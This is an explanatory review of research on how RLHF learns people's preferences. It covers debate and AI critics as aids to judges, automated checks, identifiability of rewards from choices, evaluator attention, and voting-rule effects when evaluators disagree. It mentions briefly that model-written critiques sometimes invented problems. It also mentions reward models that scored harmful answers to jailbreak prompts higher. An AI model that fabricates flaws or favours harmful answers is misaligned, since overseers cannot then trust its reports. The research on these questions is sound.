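Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with the single adviser stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because people would have reached about 50% by guessing the second time. After the debate, they were still wrong about 42% of the time.

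Pooling people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' answers after the debates by a vote that gave more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the participants didn't improve on the debates. Among people who had read a debate, answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only about 28% of the total. A developer could train on just these confident judgements, but would lose most of the data and probably the hardest cases.

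Other experiments on human judges have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways to help people judge a model's answers on subjects they were unlikely to know, and none worked better than letting them consult the model. One gave people research guidelines written by a model, and experts considered many of the guidelines unhelpful.

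The results also depend on what debate is compared with. Debate can easily beat an adviser who has to defend a false statement, but an assistant would normally defend its own answer. To avoid this problem, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a model propose its own answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

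Elasky and colleagues tested five combinations of models. In three of them, adding a critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

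These judges were AI models, so the figures don't carry over to people, though the conditions seem plausible for people too. A critique such as "the leaflet gives a lower dose for people over 75" helps a labeler who looks up the line, but a labeler who merely trusts it is relying on an unchecked critique instead of an unchecked summary. Earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues cite found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invented problems.

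Replacing human judges with weaker AI models isn't a reliable solution. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after debates rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

### Checking outcomes directly

Developers can sometimes avoid judgements of appearance altogether by rewarding an outcome that a program can check, such as whether code passes a thorough set of tests. Wen and colleagues' models trained on true correctness show the advantage of this. But an automatic check can also approve wrong answers, and this matters most on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of approved answers that are actually wrong as

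(1 − α) × ε / (α + (1 − α) × ε)

where α is the chance that the model's answer is right and ε is the chance that the check approves a wrong one. The formula assumes that the check never rejects a right answer. Suppose it approves 5% of wrong answers. If the model is right half of the time, about 5% of the approved answers are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, about 49% of them are wrong, because there are so many more wrong answers for the check to let through.

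Human experts found a similar pattern when they re-examined a sample of approved maths solutions. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong on the problems that took the fewest attempts, and 49% on those that took the most. A model trained on such approvals would often learn from wrong solutions to the problems where it most needed reliable feedback.

Automatic checks work best for unstated preferences about facts, such as wanting a summary to give the same dose as the leaflet. It is harder to write a test for a tacit sense of how much warning would frighten an elderly man. A check for the dose works by making the preference explicit, as OpenAI's written guidance for the InstructGPT labelers did.

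## Can a preference be recovered from choices alone?

An evaluator who picks the shorter of two summaries may have wanted brevity or clarity, and the choice doesn't reveal which. A thousand more choices of the same kind might not either, because a larger sample averages out chance errors but can't distinguish between preferences that lead to the same choices. This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer about what people prefer.

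### Harmless ambiguities

Some of these open questions don't matter. For example, comparisons can never determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt, but the trained model doesn't depend on that level.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about a reward function matters. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, suppose an assistant gains 5 points for reaching a certain stage of a task and loses them when it leaves that stage. Every complete attempt has the same total as it would without the bonus, so comparisons of complete attempts can't reveal the bonus, and the bonus doesn't change the best way to act.

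An unknown reward scale is a bigger problem. If evaluators always chose the better answer, their choices would reveal only the order of the answers, not whether the careful summary was worth 1 point more than the soothing one or 2. The size of the gap matters because RLHF weighs the reward against the KL penalty. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 1 point led the trained model to write the careful summary 40% of the time. A gap of 2 points would raise that to 65%.

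Knowing how someone ranks the possible results is also not enough to choose well when results depend on chance. Suppose an assistant can write an adequate summary itself, or call a tool that returns an excellent summary half of the time and a dangerous one otherwise. If the dangerous, adequate and excellent summaries are worth 0, 9 and 10, the assistant should write its own, because 9 is more than the tool's average of 5. If they are worth 0, 1 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the assistant should call the tool.

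Evaluators' mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but the inference depends on an assumption about how people err. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people pick the worse answer more often when the two are close, so the rate of mistakes measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons with mistakes of this kind reveal more about the reward than comparisons without any. They stressed that the result relies heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes, which real people are unlikely to follow perfectly.

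### Wants and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much inferring preferences from behaviour depends on such assumptions. They treated a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They assumed the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that a shortage of data couldn't be the problem.

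Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Someone who picks a soothing summary may want soothing text and choose well, want accuracy but be swayed by the pleasant tone, or want nothing in particular and click out of habit. A system that acts on its guess about which is true therefore takes a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some possible reward function would leave it short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

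Scientists normally deal with too many explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that it doesn't help here. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- The person wants nothing, and just does what they do.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
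- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always acts against their own wishes.

Each needs a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour needs nearly as much.

A more worrying rival takes the true explanation and reverses both halves. If p is the planner and R the reward function, define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

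−p(−R) = p(R)

so a person who wants the opposite of R and plans in this perverse way behaves exactly like the real person. The reversed explanation costs only two minus signs. An assistant that adopted it would try to give the father the wrong dose.

The last step of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language, but they only argued that the sensible explanation is longer, since it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and the same person may change their mind when the wording of the question changes.

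It doesn't follow that the sensible explanation is longer than the alternatives. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and the shortest way to generate it might involve the person's real wants and habits. The argument may also prove too much, because a bare list of everything that ever happened "explains" those events too, yet few physicists doubt that simplicity helps them find the laws behind them. But even if this objection succeeds, the reversed explanation differs in length from the true one by only a couple of symbols, which is too little to rely on when the choice between them decides whether someone is helped or harmed.

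Clicking on a summary is also behaviour, and in RLHF the Bradley–Terry formula serves as the planner. It assumes that people tend to choose the better answer, which rules out the reversed explanation and the absurd ones. But developers supply that assumption, and the clicks can't confirm it.

### How people infer each other's wants

People regularly work out what others want. If a friend forwards a summary that leaves out the ibuprofen warning, most people would assume the friend was in a hurry, not that they wanted to harm their father. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody can learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

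They illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand against Bob and calls his bet. If she wants his money, she may have called because she worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm him by letting him win, she may have called because his confident play led her to think his hand is even stronger. The two preferences are opposites, but either could lead her to call.

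Seeing how Alice reached her decision would help, since she either calculated from the cards or read Bob's manner. But an observer who could see her thoughts would still need to know what each one represented. Watching her when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if we assume that she then chooses the action that gets her what she wants.

A machine would need similar assumptions about people. Language models may already have picked some up, because human writing is full of remarks about who meant well and who wasn't paying attention. That wouldn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since those remarks add people's judgements to the behaviour itself. But the usual way of training a reward model doesn't use this knowledge, and gives a hurried click the same weight as a considered one.

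Predicting people well doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a stance in which we treat something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. An Alignment Forum essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, contrasts this with attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences. A reward model that predicted every click would succeed at prediction, but it would have learned the evaluators' mistakes along with what they want.

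### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined one kind of mistake in detail. An evaluator with little time may see only part of the difference between two answers. In the model,

log odds of choosing A over B = d + a × Δ

where Δ is the true reward gap, meaning the difference the evaluator would see after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier, a, is zero if none of that gap affects the choice, and grows as the evaluator takes in more of it. The default, d, covers influences that have nothing to do with the true gap, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Setting d to 0 and a to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

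Xing presents the formula as motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which getting information takes effort, but not as strictly derived from it. The more effort checking takes, the lower the multiplier.

Now suppose there are two pairs of leaflet summaries, with no default. In the first pair, the summaries have a small difference in wording, worth 0.4, that is easy to see, so attention is 1. In the second pair, one summary has the wrong dose. That difference is worth 4, but finding the error means checking a table on the leaflet's last page, so attention is only 0.1.

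| Difference between the summaries | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Better summary chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly clearer wording | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Correct dose | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a gap of 0.4, no matter how many evaluators judged them. But with full attention, people would choose the summary with the correct dose 98% of the time. Xing calls the second case "hard because hidden", as opposed to hard because close.

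Once defaults are allowed, a 60% choice rate also fits a true gap of −4, which would make the popular summary far worse. This happens if attention is 0.1 and the default is 0.8, since 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Xing proved that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the observed choices exactly. If developers could rule defaults out, the majority choice in each pair would at least indicate the better answer, but the sizes of the gaps would remain unknown. A larger reward model or a better statistical method can't solve this problem without some further assumption.

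Comparisons among three or more answers do offer a partial check. If a single reward lies behind the choices, the log odds must add up:

log odds of A over C = log odds of A over B + log odds of B over C

This holds because each term is a difference between two rewards, and B's reward cancels out. In general, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. If attention is the same for every pair, it only scales all the rewards by the same factor, and the condition still holds. If attention varies between pairs, the condition usually fails.

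Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, but the fitted reward can rank the answers in the wrong order. Suppose summaries A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so the warning missing from C is easy to notice. A has a different layout, which makes its advantages hard to see. The table follows Xing's example, with numbers added.

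| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Better summary chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The better summary wins a majority in every pair. But the log odds of A over B and B over C add up to 0.6, while the log odds of A over C are only 0.1. If each pair appears equally often, a reward model fitted to unlimited data gives A a reward of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. It ranks B first because B beats C so clearly, although evaluators chose A over B more often than not. Training on this reward would favour B over A, the better summary.

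Failing the check shows that no single reward fits the choices, but rewards that pass may still be wrong. If evaluators favour bullet points by a fixed amount in every pair, for example, the log odds still add up perfectly, and the learned reward includes that preference as if it were part of the answers' value.

### Arena votes and response times

Xing applied the check to votes on Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item with a single score. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds (measured by their weighted squares) did not fit a single score per model. When votes were simulated from a single score per model, the average was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of runs reached 4.2%.

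A single score per model doesn't quite fit the votes, but it comes close, losing only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after a rough correction for chance. The evidence of a misfit also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many people and many kinds of prompt, and, as Xing notes, a mixture of voters with different tastes can produce the same pattern. Still, the small misfit isn't very reassuring, since this test wouldn't detect defaults like the one for bullet points.

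Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements from a different experiment, in which 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap between the bars' distances from the target was known for every pair. People differed sixfold in how strongly a given gap affected their choices. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but practically none about how much closer it was. Response times did carry some information about the size of the gap, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at a bar they already mean to choose.

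Annotation companies usually record how long each judgement takes, so developers could easily try using response times to estimate the gap between two answers. But the bar task didn't test differences that are easy to miss, such as a wrong dose on the last page of a leaflet. A labeler who doesn't suspect the error has no reason to hesitate, and may decide as quickly as if the gap were obvious. Developers would need to learn how response times relate to preferences when answers are long before treating a quick decision as a sign of a large gap.

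### How much each prompt matters

Even if an evaluator sees everything and never errs, their comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't show which prompts matter more. Training needs this information because it trades some prompts off against others when a model can't improve on all of them at once. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 held-out prompts during one DPO training run, and the model's loss was higher than at the start on 27% of them.

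Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one of them, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall. They derive an impossibility theorem from this: no method that uses only such rankings can always select the best of the models that training could produce. The theorem assumes a single set of preferences, the developer's, so the problem isn't caused by disagreement between people.

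This is compatible with the proof by Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons reveal the size of reward gaps, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns data that record only which answer is better, with no information in the pattern of mistakes. Bradley–Terry would recover the sizes if people made more mistakes about unimportant differences than about important ones. But nearly everyone would reject a summary with an obvious spelling error or one with an obviously dangerous dose, so the choice rates and the fitted gaps would be about the same. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so nobody observes a choice rate for it.

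One remedy is to ask evaluators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. In one study, five labelers made more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In one pair, the answer to a question about data structures was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the labelers valued replacing it with a proper reply at 6.34. In another, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and they valued switching to the slightly more formal one at 0.13.

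A model trained on these amounts predicted amounts for new pairs with 56% lower error than a model trained on the choices alone. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of number that the test used, but it couldn't have done so well if the amounts were mostly noise. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a preference benchmark. Their evidence against Bradley–Terry, that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic curve, is weaker because Bradley–Terry describes the noise in judging one pair and doesn't limit how gaps vary from pair to pair.

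The payments were hypothetical. To put five people on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their spread, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly on average. Asking about money also doesn't help when a labeler hasn't noticed a difference, because someone who overlooks the wrong dose won't offer anything to correct it.

### Results or decisions

A learner can also go wrong about what evaluators are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compared clips of Hopper by the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, which for a task without chance events is

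regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

where V is the best total still available from a given point. Suppose each step costs a robot 1 point until it reaches a goal 10 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips collect −2 points, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second. With regret in place of reward in the logistic formula, 98% of people should prefer the first.

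Knox and colleagues also describe a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has collected more reward so far, but most viewers would surely prefer how the other car was driven.

In a simple grid-based game, regret predicted people's choices better than collected reward, and rewards fitted by assuming people choose by regret led to behaviour that served them better. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Choices based on collected reward don't guarantee this in several settings, such as when people make no mistakes or each clip shows only one step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner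 assumes they judge by reward.

For a single answer to a single prompt, the two models usually agree. They make identical predictions when both attempts start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They differ when an answer is one step in a longer task. If the assistant responds to the request for a summary by asking which other medicines the father takes, it hasn't provided a summary yet, but an evaluator may rightly prefer that reply because it could lead to a better one. A weakness of the regret model is that evaluators must be able to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise, and they suspect that training or interface design could lead people to judge according to either model.

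### Extra data and extra assumptions

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data narrows down the reward whenever each kind determines something about it that the other doesn't. They also found that most kinds leave similar things undetermined when the environment stays the same, so adding demonstrations to comparisons may help less than hoped. Data from several environments should help more, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that watching people in many situations won't necessarily separate what they want from their mistakes. Separating the two requires assuming that people choose well under certain conditions, and then creating those conditions.

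Xing's formula suggests how to tell the two kinds of pair apart. A developer could take pairs on which evaluators split roughly evenly and give a random sample of them to a pharmacist with plenty of time. The pair that differs in wording would stay near 60%, whereas the pair with the hidden dose error would move towards 98%. This identifies the preference gaps for the sampled pairs if the pharmacist sees everything that matters and applies the intended standard. More labels from hurried evaluators are a poor substitute. Near an even split, the information a choice gives about the gap depends on the square of attention, so a choice made with attention 0.1 gives about a hundredth as much as one made with attention 1.

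Some defaults are easy to remove. If evaluators favour whichever answer comes first, the developer can cancel the effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log odds. Changing the order doesn't cancel a liking for bullet points, because they move with the answer, so the developer would have to show the same content with and without them.

Developers could also replace Bradley–Terry with a more realistic model of how people choose. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) does this for decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many, and that others count the features in each patient's favour. The paper's method learns a rule for how each person simplifies each feature, then combines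 the results. It predicted choices at least as accurately as earlier models, and people can inspect its rules.

The same approach could help with summaries. A labeler who tallies might pick a summary that is shorter, friendlier and better laid out over one with the right dose, by three points to one. Under Bradley–Terry, this choice would be evidence that the dose matters less than those three qualities together. A model that accounted for tallying could treat the choice as a shortcut, but the developer would need a reason to interpret it that way. Someone who treats one dependent and five dependents alike may be saving effort, or may believe that the number shouldn't count. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a developer who needs to know which is true will have to ask the person.

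## Whose preferences are learned when people disagree?

Ouyang and colleagues named several groups whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT. The labelers, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, produced the training data. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so the model learned to do what they thought worth asking for, which might not suit the people who used their products. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps visitors on its site for as long as possible, but the visitors may not want that. The customers also weren't typical of the public, because most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees.

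Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences, or makes trade-offs that everyone would endorse. When people disagree about an answer, the system's single reward has to favour some of them over others.

It is hard to tell how much the labelers really disagreed. Any two of them made the same choice about 73% of the time. This would happen if they all had the same preference about each pair of answers but each clicked on the wrong one 16% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. It would also happen if nobody misclicked but 16% of labelers held the opposite view about each pair. Averaging their choices would remove mistakes in the first case, but minority views in the second. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two, but to save money,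 OpenAI collected only one labeler's judgement of most comparisons.

### Three jobs for an evaluator

Whether a dissenting evaluator is making a mistake depends on what the evaluator is there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under extension, evaluators judge cases as the developers would. Under evidence, they report on something independent of the developers, which may be a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or a community's attitude, such as what it finds offensive. Under authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and the developers have to respect the decision even if they disagree.

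"Capturing implicit preferences" means something different under each role.

| Role | Whose implicit preference the reward should reflect | What a dissenting choice is |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers' | An error |
| Evidence about a fact | Anyone's who wants a correct answer | Probably someone's error |
| Evidence about a community | The community's | Part of the result |
| Authority | The evaluators' own, as representatives | A vote |

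Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI selected labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On this reading, the reward should capture the researchers' tacit preferences, so a labeler who is offended by something the researchers find harmless is mistaken. Customers' wishes count because the researchers want to serve them. Coyne allows for such cases, in which the developers' own preference is to follow an outside standard.

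Anthropic's early work fits the evidence role better, since Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne's example of the authority role is a system by Gordon and colleagues that lets a developer decide which groups' judgements determine whether a comment counts as toxic, and in what proportions. Evaluators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by their judgements. Neither condition held for InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors.

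Evaluators may not know which role they have. OpenAI told labelers to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that labelers could have judged this by company policy, by community standards or by their own standards. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why evaluators often disagree, though he doesn't test this. He also warns that a company could attribute its model's behaviour to the public while keeping control of the important decisions, which would make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is.

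Coyne proposes collecting judgements about different qualities separately. A company could set its assistant's tone itself, ask a cross-section of the public what is offensive, and ask a representative group to make binding decisions about political controversies. On factual questions, such as a medication dose, he says developers know no more than evaluators. That's fair, but an ordinary labeler may know no more than the developers, so a pharmacist would be a better choice than either. Someone also has to decide what happens when the judgements conflict, for instance when the most accurate wording of a warning is also the most frightening. Coyne leaves this open, though he notes that any single reward already contains some answer.

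The evidence role also gives developers a reason to recruit varied evaluators even if they care only about accuracy. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that people in different social positions notice different errors. Their example is primatology, which overemphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field. Similarly, a labeler who has looked after an elderly parent may spot a confusing sentence in a medicine summary that other labelers would accept. The argument relies on analogy and doesn't measure how much variety helps. It is also weak if the evaluators are only meant to copy the developers' judgement.

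### One reward for a mixed crowd

Most developers pool evaluators' choices and fit one reward model to them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what this does when the choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following.

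The fitted reward provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose evaluators compare three summaries of a medicine leaflet. Summary A is blunt about side effects, B is measured and C is gentle. Sixty per cent of evaluators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the rewards that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from unlimited data, with C's set to zero.

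| Summary | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (measured) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (gentle) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Suppose evaluators compare three responses, preferring A to each of the others by 60 to 40 and B to C every time. B gets the highest reward because it always beats C. If the starting model writes all three equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the ideal trained model writes B about 95% of the time, although most evaluators prefer A.

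This may be a good outcome, because B is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% of evaluators like A least. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics usually complain that it also favours bland answers. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry reward may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule, and seemingly technical decisions can change which answer wins.

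One such decision is how to clean the data. Developers who collect several judgements of each pair often keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. Coyne considers majority labels appropriate when evaluators are extending the developers' judgement, but not when developers want to learn what a varied population thinks.

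The winner can also depend on which answers the evaluators see. If nobody had written the gentle summary, A would have beaten B. Now suppose the candidates are B, C and four near-identical versions of A, and evaluators are evenly split between any two of those versions. Each version of A then has an average win rate of 54%, and B's falls to 52%, so the blunt summaries come out ahead even though no evaluator has changed their mind. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone has to choose how to measure the similarity between answers.

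Evaluators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count. If the 60% who favour A always claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Paid labelers who never see the overall results have little reason to try this, but an organised group voting on a public site might try it.

### Strong minorities and weak majorities

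A bigger worry is that the learned reward doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

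Suppose that 80% of the students come from richer families, and that each of them loses 1 point in wasted time by reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10 points. Including the information is then worth an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so its reward is 1.4 lower than the reward for leaving it out. Low-income students who have never heard of the grant can't ask for it, so their wish to hear about it is the sort of unstated preference that RLHF is supposed to learn.

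Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned reward does rank answers by their average value if the hidden influences act like independent random noise that is similar for every answer. Mood or carelessness might meet this condition, but income doesn't in the Pell Grant case because it affects the value of one answer far more than the other.

A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when there is hidden context, no method that relies only on comparisons can always rank answers by their average value. This difficulty arises when people disagree about a single prompt, unlike Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result, which was about one developer's preferences over many prompts. Giving strong preferences more weight isn't always an improvement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the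 most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Training can then make a minority's preference disappear. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, preferred paragraphs to bullet points. If the other 82% all prefer bullet points and the starting model uses each format half of the time, the ideal model trained with a penalty weight of 1 would use paragraphs in 18% of its answers, matching the population. With a weight of 0.1, it would use them about once in four million answers. Real training wouldn't follow the formula that far, but Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which training narrowed the range of a model's answers or amplified majority views.

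The 18% estimate is about individuals and does not compare countries. A model can adapt its formatting to each user, but adapting to a user's preferences about how it discusses religion or a disputed election is harder because other people have a stake in what it tells that user.

### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has an average value μ and a spread σ, and

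P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose A's average is 1 point above B's. If the square root equals 1, A wins 84% of the time, and if it equals 5, A wins only 58%. A large spread is a sign that the answer's value depends on something that the model can't see. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it doesn't shrink as the developer collects more data.

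They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some evaluators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They mixed the two sets without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. The method detected the missing information as a drop in how much of the variation in value the answers themselves could explain, from 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone to 53% for the mixed data.

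They then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it scored the more helpful answer to ordinary requests higher. The distributional model in the table is a second version, which estimates a probability for each of several possible values.

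| Reward model | Data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious value | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's estimated range, so an answer scores well only if nearly all of that range is acceptable. Estimating the range reduced the preference for harmful answers only when the researchers also used this cautious score. The version that estimates an average and a spread improved less, with its rate of preferring harmful answers falling to 20.3%.

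This result is useful to developers who have mixed two sets of instructions, but it is only indirect evidence about groups of people with different values. The researchers also compared scores on fixed pairs and didn't train a chatbot. Cautious scoring gives whoever objects most strongly something close to a veto. That works well for jailbreaks, but it would work badly for a leaflet about contraception if a few evaluators considered any mention of the subject offensive.

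Another approach is to ask each person for more than one comparison. If half of the evaluators strongly prefer a blunt summary and half a gentle one, each summary wins 50% of the time, but the same happens if nobody cares. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but a second can help because people with firm views will tend to choose the same way twice. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of evaluator there are and how common each one is. A developer could then decide openly how to weigh each type's preferences, for example by favouring an answer that everyone finds fairly good over one that half love and half dislike.

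Developers can also avoid using a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers, on average, win at least half of their comparisons with any rival policy's answers. With the three leaflet summaries, it would always choose A. Sometimes no answer beats all the others. If a third of evaluators rank the summaries A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Nash policy would then choose each summary a third of the time.

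Halpern and colleagues also report that, among rules that use one anonymous comparison per person, this method guarantees nearly the smallest possible worst-case loss of average benefit. When evaluators choose very consistently, the worst-case loss for standard RLHF without a KL penalty is at least about twice as large. But the guarantee wouldn't help the students who need the Pell Grant. With only two options, leaving the grant out wins 80% of the comparisons, so the Nash policy would leave it out as well.

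### What a crowd has in common

People who disagree about a lot may still share some preferences, and pooling their choices should preserve these. In the leaflet example, all the evaluators prefer B to C, and B's average win rate is well above C's. Under the conditions of the Borda result, an answer that everyone prefers to another always has a higher average win rate, because it also does at least as well against every third answer.

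Lin and Brown used this fact in their proof about crowds whose members all apply the same large penalty to unsafe actions. Their proof is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that pooled comparisons can capture an unstated preference even when people want different things.

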